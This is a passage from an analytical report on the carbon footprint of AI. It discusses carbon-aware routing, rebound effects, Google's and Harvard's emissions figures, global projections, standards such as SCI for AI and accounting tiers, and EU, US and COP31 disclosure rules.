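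The emissions figures are also too high for a busy service, because the researchers measured energy while processing one request at a time. The delays are hard to interpret because the answers came from two outside services, which may explain why the smallest model was slower than the largest.

### Conversations that lose their cache

GAR treats every request as independent, but most chat requests continue a conversation. If the next turn goes to another data centre or a different model, the chips can't use the cache of the earlier turns and have to process them again.

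Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Context Is Not Free*, work out when a move still saves carbon. For a single turn with the same model and type of GPU, it does so only if:

> new grid's intensity ÷ current grid's intensity < energy with the cache ÷ energy without it

Take a conversation of 4,096 tokens, a new message of 128 and an answer of 256. Zhang and colleagues assume that an output token takes six times as much energy as a new input token, and a cached token 5% as much. Counting in units of one new input token, the turn takes:

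> With the cache: 128 + 0.05 × 4,096 + 6 × 256 ≈ 1,869
>
> Without it: 128 + 4,096 + 6 × 256 = 5,760

The ratio is 0.32, so the new grid has to be at least 68% cleaner. If the current grid emits 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the new one has to emit less than about 130.

This threshold is sensitive to the 5% figure, which comes from prices, although Zhang and colleagues cite measurements of 4.5–8.4%. The research on agents discussed earlier suggests 17–32%, and at 25% the new grid would need to be only 53% cleaner. The calculation also ignores later turns. If the conversation stayed on the new grid, those turns would use its cleaner electricity without another full rebuild.

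Zhang and colleagues built a router, CarbonRouter, that accounts for these costs when it chooses the model, GPU and region for each turn. If it predicts that a conversation it moved would soon move back, it keeps the conversation where it is. They simulated the router using real conversations and 2025 carbon intensities from Austria, Great Britain, Belgium and California.

CarbonRouter emitted 16% less than FairCarbon, a router that makes the same choices but ignores the cache. In conversations of more than 30 turns, it emitted 23% less. On one of the two sets of conversations, it cut the share of earlier tokens that the chips had to reprocess from 28% to 9%.

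It also emitted 54% less than a system that kept each conversation in one place whenever possible, but only part of this reduction came from using a different grid. The other system ran at least 82% of requests on the largest model, because a conversation that moved to that model for one hard question rarely left it. FairCarbon emitted 13% less than a version of GAR confined to one region, which is a better indication of the benefit of moving between regions.

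CarbonRouter's advantage over FairCarbon on the same conversations also shrank when capacity was limited, from 15% when the regions' total capacity was twice the peak demand to 9% when it equalled the peak. All these figures rely on modelled energy use and on the grids' carbon intensities rather than their marginal emissions.

### Solar panels beside the servers

A data centre can also try to match its work to the output of its own solar panels. Özcan and colleagues report that solar power could offset up to 69.2% of inference emissions in an illustrative case, but this figure doesn't measure the savings from shifting work.

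A simulation tested 400,000 requests to a small Llama model in northern California, with 600 watts of solar panels and a small battery. The work used 5.9 kWh, which would have caused 2.47 kg of emissions on grid electricity alone. The panels offset 1.71 kg of that, or 69%. Because the requests ran on a fixed schedule regardless of sunlight, this result mostly reflects the size of the panels relative to the load. Larger panels would have raised the percentage without any change to the computing.

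The simulation suggests that better timing could help. Much of the work ran when the grid was dirty, and the battery sat idle 65% of the time. But Özcan and colleagues didn't simulate a schedule that responded to the available sunlight, so their results don't show how much one would save.

### Flexible demand as a service to the grid

Sukprasert and colleagues suggest that data centres might do more good by using their flexibility to support the grid. Through demand response, grid operators already pay some customers to use less electricity when supply is tight. A 2012 field study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, cited by Wiesner and colleagues, found that data centres could take part by postponing work, moving it elsewhere, idling equipment or adjusting their cooling.

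In Google's 2021 data, clusters on the same campus responded differently on the same day. Two each cut their power by about 8% when the grid was dirtiest, one for six hours and the other for three. A third made no meaningful cut because it had too little flexible work. Google timed these cuts for carbon-intensive hours, but an operator could use the same hourly limits to reduce power use during electricity shortages.

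An AI company with a lot of training or program search to do could probably cut its power use further than one that mainly serves live chats. A data centre that reliably uses less power at the busiest hours may also reduce the number of power stations and lines the grid needs, even if the carbon intensity of the electricity is the same all day.

Demand response doesn't necessarily reduce emissions, though. Its usual aims are to keep the grid stable and to save money. A data centre could meet a request to use less grid power by running its diesel generators, which would relieve the grid but probably increase emissions. An operator that wants credit for cutting carbon should therefore report how it reduced its demand and when it did the postponed work, as well as how many megawatts it cut.

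## Efficiency per task and total emissions

Using less energy per token, stopping computation earlier and running on cleaner electricity all lower the emissions of a given task. Total emissions also depend on how many tasks people run and how demanding those tasks are, and both have grown quickly.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) reported in 2026 that the energy needed for an AI task had fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years. For example, the energy used by Google's median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold. But data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, and those focused on AI used 50% more.

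Total energy use is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy for a given task fell to a tenth while the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by half, they did the equivalent of about 15 times as many such tasks. This estimate is rough, partly because the data centres also train models. Major providers reported only three times as many active users, so much of the growth probably came from heavier use by each person.

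According to the IEA, reasoning, agentic tasks and video generation can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Replacing every conventional internet search worldwide with a simple AI answer would take less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

### Google's 2025 figures

Google's results show the same pattern within one company. The table combines figures from *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* (Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, 2026) and *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (Axios, 2026).

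| Google | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Electricity use | +37% |
| Emissions from electricity | −3% |
| Scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions | −2% |
| Supply-chain emissions | +25% |
| Total emissions | +18% |

Emissions from electricity fell only because market-based accounting credits Google for the clean power it buys. They fell by 3% while electricity use rose by 37%, which means emissions per kilowatt-hour fell by 29%. The grids that supply Google are getting cleaner much more slowly. Their average carbon intensity fell by 6% the year before, and if it fell by 6% again, Google's location-based emissions rose by about 29%.

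The percentages in the table also imply that the supply chain accounted for about three-quarters of Google's total. Axios attributes most of the overall increase to the manufacture of AI hardware, such as chips and servers. The total leaves out some scope 3 emissions because Google uses a narrower boundary for its climate targets. It covers Search, YouTube and the rest of Google's business, so AI caused only part of the 18% rise.

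### The Harvard study of large US data centres

Few companies publish the electricity use of individual data centres. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, describes how a Harvard team estimated it from outside:

1. The team compiled a list of 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, and checked each one against satellite images.
2. It modelled each site's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how busy the machines were, so the team used a range of assumptions.
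3. It used government data on the power stations in each region to convert the electricity into emissions.

The sites used an estimated 82 TWh (range 68 to 99), or about 1.8% of all US electricity. They emitted an estimated 25.7 million tonnes of CO2 (range 21 to 31 million), or about 313 grams per kilowatt-hour. The emissions estimate is location-based and excludes emissions from making the hardware.

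News reports gave different totals for the same study. Borenstein and McDermott (2026) reported 28.3 million tons in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, which is the central estimate in American short tons. The journalist Emily Atkin reported 31 million tonnes, the top of the range.

The last peer-reviewed estimate was 10.5 million tonnes, based on data from 2018. Some of the increase since then is real growth, so the older study wasn't necessarily wrong. The new total is far from complete. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* puts the electricity use of about 2,800 US data centres at roughly 250 TWh in 2025, three times the Harvard figure.

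### How much of this is AI

The Harvard total covers all activity in the buildings, including ordinary cloud computing. Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context* estimates AI's share of data-centre electricity in recent years at 5–15%, while Allianz Trade's *Code, carbon, kilowatts* (2026) estimates it at 15–20%. Applying these shares to the Harvard total gives 1.3 to 5.1 million tonnes for AI. The true figure may well be higher, because the largest sites probably do more AI work than the average data centre, but companies don't publish the split between AI and other computing.

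Counting all data-centre emissions as AI emissions can greatly overstate AI's footprint. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) does this, and its model starts with the AI sector emitting 220 million tonnes in 2020. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) estimates that AI-oriented data centres worldwide emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024. The larger figure includes hardware manufacturing, but that can't plausibly explain a tenfold gap, especially as AI was much smaller in 2020.

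### The rebound effect

When a task becomes cheaper, people usually do more of it. The rebound effect is the part of an efficiency saving that this extra use cancels out. If the extra use outweighs the saving, total energy use rises, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which measures how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose a *k*-fold efficiency gain cuts both the energy and the price of a task to 1/*k* of what they were. If the elasticity is constant, the number of tasks rises by a factor of *k*^*e*, so:

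> change in total energy = k^e × (1/k) = k^(e − 1)

Energy use falls if *e* is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. For a tenfold efficiency gain:

| Elasticity *e* | Number of tasks | Total energy | Share of the expected saving lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | × 0.10 | none |
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | × 10 | unchanged | all |
| 1.2 | × 16 | × 1.6 | more than all |

The formula applies only when the price falls as much as the energy use, which isn't true of every efficiency gain. The AlphaEvolve search described earlier cost about $5,400 and used an estimated 430 kWh, worth about $34 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Halving the electricity use alone would cut the cost by only 0.3%, so hardly anyone would run more searches.

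Most of the price of AI computation covers things other than electricity, including chips. A smaller model or a larger batch gets more work out of each chip and each kilowatt-hour, so it can lower prices a lot and cause a large rebound in use. Running chips at a slower clock speed saves electricity but doesn't make them more productive, so it should cause very little rebound.

### How strongly demand for AI responds to price

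No one seems to have reliably measured *e* for AI, so modellers assume a value. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) adds AI to a model of the US energy system and tests price elasticities of 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2. Electricity use stays within 5% of the baseline in every case.

The test holds efficiency constant, so the price of computing is unlikely to change much, and the result is weak evidence that rebound is negligible. With a tenfold price cut and the same elasticities, the formula above gives an 84% fall in total energy at an elasticity of 0.2 but a 58% rise at 1.2.

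In the same model, demand depends much more on income elasticity, which measures how much more AI people use as they get richer. Raising this elasticity from 2.5 to 3.5 increases mid-century electricity use by 146%, and lowering it to 1.6 cuts that use by 56%. These elasticity values are also assumptions.

Growth in AI use doesn't prove a large rebound, because people also use AI more when it gets better or when they learn what it can do. Suppose, using the rough figures for 2025, that prices and energy per task both fell tenfold while the amount of work rose 15-fold. If lower prices caused none of that growth, *e* is zero, and the same work would have used ten times as much electricity without the efficiency gains. If lower prices caused all of it, *e* is about 1.18, and the efficiency gains are the reason electricity use rose by half. The totals are also consistent with any value of *e*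 in between.

The effects of better models and lower prices on use are also hard to separate. Long reasoning and agents became practical partly because token prices fell, so some of the growth in use that seems to come from new abilities comes from lower prices.

The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need, to last until at least the end of 2027. While customers want more computing than operators can supply, a more efficient model lets the same chips serve more requests, so their electricity use hardly falls. Total electricity use then depends mostly on how many chips companies can buy and how many data centres they can connect to the grid.

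### Forecasts that proved too high

Oviedo and colleagues point out that past forecasts overstated how much electricity data centres would use. Forecasters who extrapolate the growth of computing can easily miss the efficiency gains that accompany it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory credits higher server utilisation and more efficient computing with holding down data centres' energy use over the past decade, according to *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*.

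Oviedo and colleagues estimate that operators could cut the energy per query a further 8- to 20-fold. Shortages of chips and grid connections also limit how fast the industry can grow. They make the most aggressive near-term scenarios less likely, so the IEA has kept its central projection close to the one it made in 2025, despite booming investment.

In that projection, data centres use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity, up from 485 TWh in 2025. Carbon Brief compares an earlier version of the projection with other sources of growth in electricity demand between 2024 and 2030. Data centres add 530 TWh, or 8% of the total increase, while air conditioning adds 651 TWh, electric vehicles 838 TWh and industry 1,936 TWh.

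Some past savings can't be repeated, which weakens this argument. Google's data centres use only 9% extra electricity for cooling and other overhead, so even eliminating that overhead would offset less than three months of growth at the company's 2025 rate. A small share of global growth can also be a large share of growth in one place, such as Virginia, which has 142 of the 403 sites in the Harvard study.

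### New demand met by gas

The opposite case is based on what companies are building now. Joshi (2026), in *State of AI Climate Impact 2026*, finds that a selection of major US data-centre projects are getting 70% of their power from fossil fuels, 15% from grids that partly use them and 15% from renewables. Between August 2024 and August 2026, the fossil-fuel share of potential generation from power projects waiting to connect to US grids rose from 26% to 51%.

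If this continues, efficiency gains may not be enough to cut total emissions. A gas plant can run for decades, and if AI needs less of its output, the owner may sell the rest to someone else. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* adds that a data centre with its own gas plant doesn't benefit when the local grid gets cleaner.

One of Joshi's examples is Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase of 1.7 gigawatts of gas-fired generators, which Joshi expects to emit about 6 million tonnes a year. This estimate is plausible but uncertain. The IEA calculates that a data centre relying on its own gas plants needs 30–70% more capacity than it uses, so the generators would run at 59–77% of full output on average. They would then emit 3.9 to 5.2 million tonnes a year at 450 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 5.6 to 7.3 million at the 640 grams used in the CLEER Dashboard.

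Developers propose many projects that they never build, so plans are a weaker guide than purchases. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of US data-centre projects with planned on-site gas power had started clearing land or building. It expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. Joshi's 70% figure also comes from a selection of projects, so it may not represent the whole industry.

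### Comparing the projections

The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double from 2024 to 2035, to about 350 million tonnes. EHN's *Lack of big tech transparency hides reality of data center environmental costs* puts the 2024 level at 182 million. The United Nations University estimates 189 million tonnes for 2025 (Associated Press, *Energy, water use and pollution of AI and data centers*, 2026) and projects 399 million for 2030 (*UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, 2026). Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues estimate an additional 24 to 44 million tonnes a year from AI servers in the United States alone (*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers*, 2025).

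| Projection | What it covers | Recent emissions | Projected emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | All data centres | 182 Mt in 2024 | 350 Mt in 2035 |
| UN University | All data centres | 189 Mt in 2025 | 399 Mt in 2030 |
| *AI climate trajectories* | AI-oriented data centres | 20.4 Mt in 2024 | 68.7 Mt in 2030 |
| The same, with net-zero policies for grids | AI-oriented data centres | 20.4 Mt in 2024 | 48.3 Mt in 2030 |

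The top two projections have almost the same electricity use in 2030, at 950 and 935 TWh, and differ more in the carbon intensity of that electricity. The UN University's figures imply about 422 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2025 and 427 in 2030, so it seems to assume that electricity gets no cleaner. The IEA's figures imply a fall from about 440 grams in 2024 to less than 370 in 2035, even if data centres' electricity use stops growing after 2030.

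Cleaner grids alone don't stop the growth, though. In the bottom row, emissions from AI-oriented data centres still more than double in six years.

Joshi expects much higher emissions than either global projection. If current trends continue unchecked, Joshi writes, AI's emissions will dwarf those of both international aviation and international shipping, which each emit several hundred million tonnes a year. That would put AI's emissions alone far above what the IEA expects from the electricity used by all data centres. Joshi includes hardware by counting emissions over the whole life cycle, but the forecast also extrapolates rapid growth, as earlier forecasts did. There is stronger evidence that new data centres are turning to gas than that their emissions will overtake aviation's.

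National forecasts are just as sensitive to assumptions. The UK government's revised estimate of emissions from its planned AI expansion is 34 to 123 million tonnes between 2025 and 2035, according to the Irish Examiner's *Climate impact of AI vastly underestimated amid warning over data centres*. Emissions near the low end would require more efficient AI and a faster shift to clean power.

### Emissions avoided elsewhere

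AI companies also argue that their products reduce other people's emissions. These claims compare actual emissions with a baseline, an estimate of what emissions would have been without the products. Nobody can measure a baseline, so the size of the claimed reduction can depend more on which baseline is chosen than on anything the company did.

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) makes two claims of this kind for 2025. One is that efficient hardware, efficient software and clean-energy purchases avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in the company's own operations and supply chain, compared with a scenario in which Google took none of these actions. Brandt writes that the company's footprint would have been five times as large in that scenario.

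That scenario is hard to believe if it includes the same amount of computing. Google would have needed far more machines and electricity to do 2025's work with inefficient equipment, and would probably have done less of it. Holding the work constant assumes that *e* is zero, meaning there is no rebound. Google also had a financial reason to become more efficient, whatever its climate goals.

The other claim is that nine products enabled people outside the company to cut emissions by 41 million tonnes, about three times Google's own. Each product's saving has to be measured against its own baseline, which for fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps is the route each driver would otherwise have taken. Suppose the suggested routes emit 100 tonnes less than the fastest ones. If drivers would have saved 40 of those tonnes without the suggestions, Google Maps saved 60. If cheaper journeys then lead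 to extra driving that emits 20 tonnes, the saving falls to 40.

Even if the 41 million tonnes is right, it is little evidence of the benefits of chatbots and agents. The nine products include Nest thermostats, a tool for planning solar panels and Waymo's self-driving cars, and most of them don't need a large language model. Google could have offered them without most of its recent data-centre construction. The company counted only five products the year before, as Axios notes, so part of any increase in the total comes from counting more products.

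The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, about 3% of global final energy consumption. This is roughly 3,600 TWh, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But the estimate depends on overcoming barriers such as poor data and a shortage of digital skills. The IEA also calculates that faster economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, which could cancel the whole saving.

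Al Gore, the former US vice president, told Borenstein and McDermott that the economist Nicholas Stern expects advanced AI to cut greenhouse gas emissions by 6–9% by 2030. That is a larger percentage than the energy saving the IEA considers possible, and it would come five years sooner.

Simon Stiell, the UN's climate chief, rejected this kind of reasoning at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026, saying, "Claims about future emissions savings cannot excuse rising pollution now". Today's emissions are certain, and much of the CO2 stays in the atmosphere for centuries, whereas the savings depend on what other people do later. The savings may still be real, and blocking a data centre that enabled large cuts elsewhere would be a mistake. But a company that uses future savings to justify a new data centre would have to show what that data centre makes possible, since thermostats and route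 planners already work without it.

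## Standards, disclosure rules and sustainability frameworks

Companies have a lot of freedom in how they present their emissions, and standards limit it by settling some choices in advance. A standard for AI has to specify the measurement boundary, the carbon intensity, the unit and who does the reporting. Deciding who reports is hard because a company that runs agents all day usually can't meter the machines they run on, and the company that can doesn't decide how the agents are used.

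### The Software Carbon Intensity standard

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) is a general method for scoring software. ISO/IEC (2024) published it as an international standard in March 2024. The score is:

> SCI = (E × I + M) per R

E is the kilowatt-hours of electricity used, I is the electricity's carbon intensity, M is the job's share of embodied emissions, and R is the unit, such as a request or a user.

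Clean-energy certificates, power purchase agreements and offsets can't lower an SCI score, so the only ways to improve it are to use less electricity, less hardware or cleaner power. To calculate a score, Google would have to use its grids' carbon intensity of 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, not the 94 grams it reports after counting its contracts.

The Green Software Foundation's standard is looser about grid carbon intensity, accepting average, short-run marginal or long-run marginal figures. On a grid that averages 100 grams per kilowatt-hour but meets extra demand with gas at 450 grams, two people could follow the standard and get operational emissions that differ by a factor of 4.5.

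Setting the boundary also requires judgement. E should include machines that the software reserves but doesn't use, and the score must cover everything that contributes significantly to running the software. The standard lists testing, backups and model training as candidates, but whoever calculates the score decides what is significant and must disclose the boundary.

### The extension for AI

The Green Software Foundation ratified SCI for AI, an extension of its Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification, in December 2025, after workshops with more than 20 member organisations, including Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to the foundation's *How do you measure AI's carbon footprint?*, the participants had reviewed existing measures, such as AI Energy Score and EcoLogits, and found that none had broad agreement or a route to certification. The project page, *Measure AI's Carbon Footprint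 with Purpose*, lists the extension as ratified, with submission to ISO planned for the second quarter of 2026.

SCI for AI splits the footprint into two scores. The provider score covers collecting data, training and testing a model, while the consumer score covers running it. This gives each side a number it can influence, but a customer who sees only the consumer score won't know about the emissions from training and failed experiments.

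The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the units for reporting AI emissions. Consumers report emissions per token for language models and per workflow execution for agents. Providers can report them per arithmetic operation, per training token or per parameter.

Some of these units create the wrong incentive. The foundation intends the per-parameter score to encourage compact models, but dividing emissions by the number of parameters favours large ones. A developer that doubled a model's parameters and raised its training emissions by half would lower the model's score by a quarter.

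### One agent task with three winners

Suppose three agents attempt the same kind of coding task on a grid at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour. A run of agent C uses 0.060 kWh, including idle machines and cooling, and its share of embodied emissions is 3 grams:

> 0.060 × 400 + 3 = 27 g per run

The other two agents work differently. Agent A rereads a lot of text, and agent B keeps stopping to ask the user what to do. All the inputs are invented:

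| Per run | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.080 kWh | 0.040 kWh | 0.060 kWh |
| Embodied emissions | 4 g | 2 g | 3 g |
| Tokens, including cache reads | 3 million | 0.6 million | 1 million |
| Prompts from the user | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| Runs that solve the task | 60% | 40% | 90% |

Each agent comes first by a different unit:

| Unit | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
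| Per million tokens | **12 g** | 30 g | 27 g |
| Per prompt | 12 g | **3 g** | 27 g |
| Per run | 36 g | **18 g** | 27 g |
| Per solved task | 60 g | 45 g | **30 g** |

Agent A has the lowest emissions per token because it processes so many tokens, and agent B has the lowest per prompt because it needs so many prompts. B also has the lowest emissions per run, which corresponds to the unit that SCI for AI specifies for agents, but it fails more often than it succeeds. A company that wants working code with the lowest emissions should choose agent C.

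A solved task is easy to define for code with a good set of tests, but not for a research summary, where a provider could improve its score by accepting poor work. The provider could publish emissions per run together with the success rate, so that readers can calculate emissions per solved task and check how it judged success.

A program search fits the standard only loosely. An analyst could treat a whole search as one workflow execution, with candidate testing inside the boundary. But a search with 800 proposals and one with 8,000 would both count as one execution, so the score means little unless the analyst also reports the search's size and the quality of the program it found.

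### Four tiers for company accounts

Companies that buy AI services know what they were billed for but not how much electricity it took. Llopis-Garcia (2026), in *Accounting for Purchased Artificial Intelligence Inference in Corporate Greenhouse Gas Inventories*, sets out four ways of estimating the emissions, depending on the data a company has:

| Tier | What the buyer needs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
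| 3 | The provider's figure for this customer's emissions | Use it as reported |
| 2a | Token counts for each model | Multiply by a factor for the model and region |
| 2b | The number of messages or users | Estimate the tokens, then continue as in 2a |
| 1 | The amount spent | Multiply by an average for the computer services industry |

Tier 3 is currently empty because no major provider gives customers independently checked figures for each model or service. Amazon, Google and Microsoft report cloud emissions to their customers, but as of October 2026 none broke down the emissions from AI use by model.

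Tier 1 is easy but crude. Its example factor is 0.118 kg of CO2e per euro, an average that includes software development and consulting. At that rate, a program search costing €5,000 would count as 590 kg before any adjustment for inflation, while the estimate for the $5,400 AlphaEvolve search was 148 kg. Llopis-Garcia finds that spending-based figures are 1.7 to 12.3 times the estimates based on tokens. They also reflect the benefit of switching to a smaller model or a cleaner region only through changes in price.

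Tier 2a suits agents best, because it treats cache reads separately. It converts all tokens into "effective tokens", which are weighted by energy:

> effective tokens = (output + 0.30 × new input + 0.05 × cached input) ÷ 1.339

The division avoids counting prefill twice, since the benchmark behind the method already includes some of it. In a hypothetical agent session with 950,000 cached tokens, 45,000 new input tokens and 5,000 output tokens, the formula converts the total of one million tokens into about 49,000 effective tokens, 72% of which come from cache reads.

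The result therefore depends heavily on the weight for cached input. The formula sets the energy use of a cached token at 17% of that of a new one, the low end of the 17–32% range suggested by research on agents. At 32%, the session's effective tokens, and most of its estimated emissions, would rise by 66%.

Tier 2b is a poor fit for agents. If a product doesn't report message counts, the method assumes 30 messages a month for each active user. Hausfather sent about twenty times as many, and each led to a dozen model calls on average. Tier 2b also assumes that only 5% of conversations use long reasoning, based on data from early 2025. For an example firm of 200 people, raising this share to 24% increases annual emissions from 8.5 kg to 12.9 kg.

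Llopis-Garcia puts emissions at 0.039 kg per million billed tokens for a medium-sized model on a grid with the world's average carbon intensity. Uncertainty in the inputs changes this by −18% to +29%. How providers run their machines is a larger source of uncertainty, since a less efficient setup would multiply the figure by 2.8. Other published energy estimates that could apply to such a model are 2.4 to 7.2 times as high, so the figure may well be too low. Nobody has tested the method against metered energy.

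In another example, fifty developers using coding agents emit 2.1 tonnes a year with a medium-sized model and 8.3 tonnes with a frontier model. The frontier figure is 166 kg per developer, a little under half the annual rate for Hausfather's heavy use. The two estimates are compatible but don't confirm each other, because they cover different amounts of work and both depend on assumptions about cache reads.

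### Watershed's white paper

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, a white paper from the carbon-accounting company Watershed, is the source of several default values used earlier. Its method has three tiers, depending on whether a company has data on its spending, its token use or its provider's own figures. It covers emissions from training, inference, data-centre overhead and hardware. Watershed consulted its customers Block and Okta while developing the method, which it describes as a "defensible starting point", as quoted by Trellis.

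Llopis-Garcia reports default values of 0.32 watt-hours per thousand input tokens and 0.96 per thousand output tokens, before a PUE of 1.10 is applied. Hardware adds 17 grams of CO2e per million tokens, and training is listed separately at 100 grams per million.

These defaults can greatly overstate the energy agents use if an accountant applies the input figure to cache reads. The estimate for the million-token session above would then be about 356 watt-hours. It falls to 55 watt-hours if the accountant assumes, as Hausfather did, that each cache read uses a tenth as much energy as new input.

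Watershed estimates that an agent workflow uses 50 to 500 watt-hours, or 17 to 171 grams of CO2e at its average carbon intensity for US electricity. The two best-documented cases fall outside this range, with Couch's median session using an estimated 41 watt-hours and Hausfather's about 600. The range could still be right, because a session may include several workflows or only part of one. But a company with token logs should base its estimate on those instead of counting workflows.

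### SEAL and CLEER

SEAL, developed by Pathania and colleagues at Accenture, estimates the energy used by a single prompt. The user enters the number of input and output tokens, the model's size, how quickly it responds, the type of chip and the model's scores on two quality tests. Statistical models trained on about 3,000 benchmark results estimate the energy of prefill and decode separately. For closed models, the user has to guess the size and the chip.

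The average error was 5–7% for models within the data's size range, which went up to 111 billion parameters. In tests of predictions beyond the training range, it was 25–32%. Many commercial models probably have more than 111 billion parameters, so the higher error range is more relevant to them.

SEAL's estimates for two Llama 2 models were 22% and 17% higher than outside measurements. The paper gives these errors as 19.5% and 16%, apparently because it divides each difference by the average of the estimate and the measurement instead of by the measurement.

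These error rates are weak evidence about commercial services. The smaller Llama model used 350 joules to write 64 tokens, or about 5.5 joules per token, which suggests that it was serving one request at a time. Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size, used 0.081 joules per token in a batch of 64. SEAL also relies on response times, which can rise when an operator fills its batches to save energy. An analyst could apply SEAL to every call an agent makes, but it has no input for cache reads.

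CLEER, Sustainable AI Group's method for closed models, gives figures for six kinds of session, which is convenient for companies without token logs. But the group hasn't published the per-token values behind these figures, so a company can't easily adapt them to sessions of a different length. Llopis-Garcia reports that CLEER's combined uncertainties could raise a result by 62%.

All the methods based on tokens leave out the energy used to test candidates in a program search. They cover only what the model reads and writes, while the tests run on other machines, which may belong to the customer. In the AlphaEvolve example, testing would add about 80 kWh to the 430 kWh used for output tokens. A company has to add this energy from its own electricity or cloud records.

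### Disclosure rules in the European Union

The EU has three rules that bear on AI's emissions. Each puts the duty on a different company:

| Rule | Who discloses | What they disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Energy consumption of the model | Regulators |
| Energy Efficiency Directive | Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment | Electricity use and other data for each site | Regulators; the public sees mainly national totals |
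| Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Emissions, including significant scope 3 categories | The public |

The AI Act requires developers to document a model's "known or estimated" energy consumption and make this documentation available to the EU's AI Office and national authorities. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The July 2026 amendment delayed the rules for high-risk systems but did not change these provisions or their dates.

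The Act doesn't make clear whether "energy consumption of the model" includes inference. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training, because the phrase appears in a list of information about how the developer built the model. The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a form that covers training and, where applicable, inference. But according to the Green Software Foundation, developers can claim an exemption if their hardware or cloud supplier won't give them critical information. The Act doesn't require an energy figure for agents, and customers have no right to see the document.

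The foundation also objects that the Act covers energy but not carbon. By its figures, training that uses 1,000 megawatt-hours emits about 20 tonnes of CO2e in Sweden and 700 in Poland, but the documentation would show the same energy use for both. The foundation is promoting its own standard, though it acknowledges that energy is easier to verify and doesn't require regulators to choose between competing carbon figures. Requiring the location of the computing as well as the energy would solve most of the problem, because anyone could then calculate the emissions by whichever method they prefer.

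The AI Act also provides for European standards on the energy efficiency of AI. The Commission has to report on their progress by August 2028 and may propose binding measures if they prove inadequate. Until then, developers can choose their own estimation method, so even regulators may not be able to compare two models.

The EU's data-centre rules, adopted in 2023 and 2024, cover all computing in a building, including agents and program searches, so the reported figures don't separate out the electricity used for AI. Operators send detailed figures to an EU database each year, but the Commission keeps those for individual sites confidential. Residents who want to know how much electricity a nearby data centre uses may therefore have to rely on what its owner chooses to publish.

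Company reporting is public and may create the most demand for better data. Large companies must report significant categories of scope 3 emissions if climate change is material to their business. From the 2027 financial year, revised standards also call for a separate figure, where applicable, for purchased cloud computing and data-centre services. That figure could include all AI use, but it won't separate emissions from AI agents from those of file storage.

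### The United States

Brookings notes that American technology companies have no general duty to disclose their energy use. California passed a law in 2023 that requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions, with scope 3 reporting due to start in 2027. Business groups have challenged the law in court. Like the European rules for companies, it covers total emissions rather than the energy used by any particular model.

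### The COP31 pledge

Türkiye, the host of the COP31 climate talks, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched the voluntary *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* on 16 November 2026. Signatories commit to cleaner power for AI, responsible purchasing, support for measuring environmental impacts, and help for developing countries that want to use AI for climate work.

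ITU (2026) announced these as "measurable actions" and promised annual tracking until 2030. The text that signatories agree to is much weaker. Its objectives "create no new obligations", and the annual review covers the signatories' collective progress, so a company could sign it without publishing anything.

An annex lets governments choose further commitments. One is to "progressively request" that AI providers disclose energy and environmental data, and another is to start publishing a national inventory of emissions from digital technology. The pledge could lead to real disclosure if governments with large data-centre industries made the first commitment a condition of public contracts. The pledge doesn't mention agents or program search.

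World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026) called for firmer follow-through three weeks before the pledge's launch. The pledge opened with 90 endorsers, including nine countries, according to *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). South Korea was the only significant user of AI among the countries, and Alibaba was the only large technology company to endorse the pledge. Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about it. Amazon declined to comment but pointed to its new target of cutting the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030. Because that target applies to emissions per kilowatt-hour, Amazon could meet it even if its total emissions grew.

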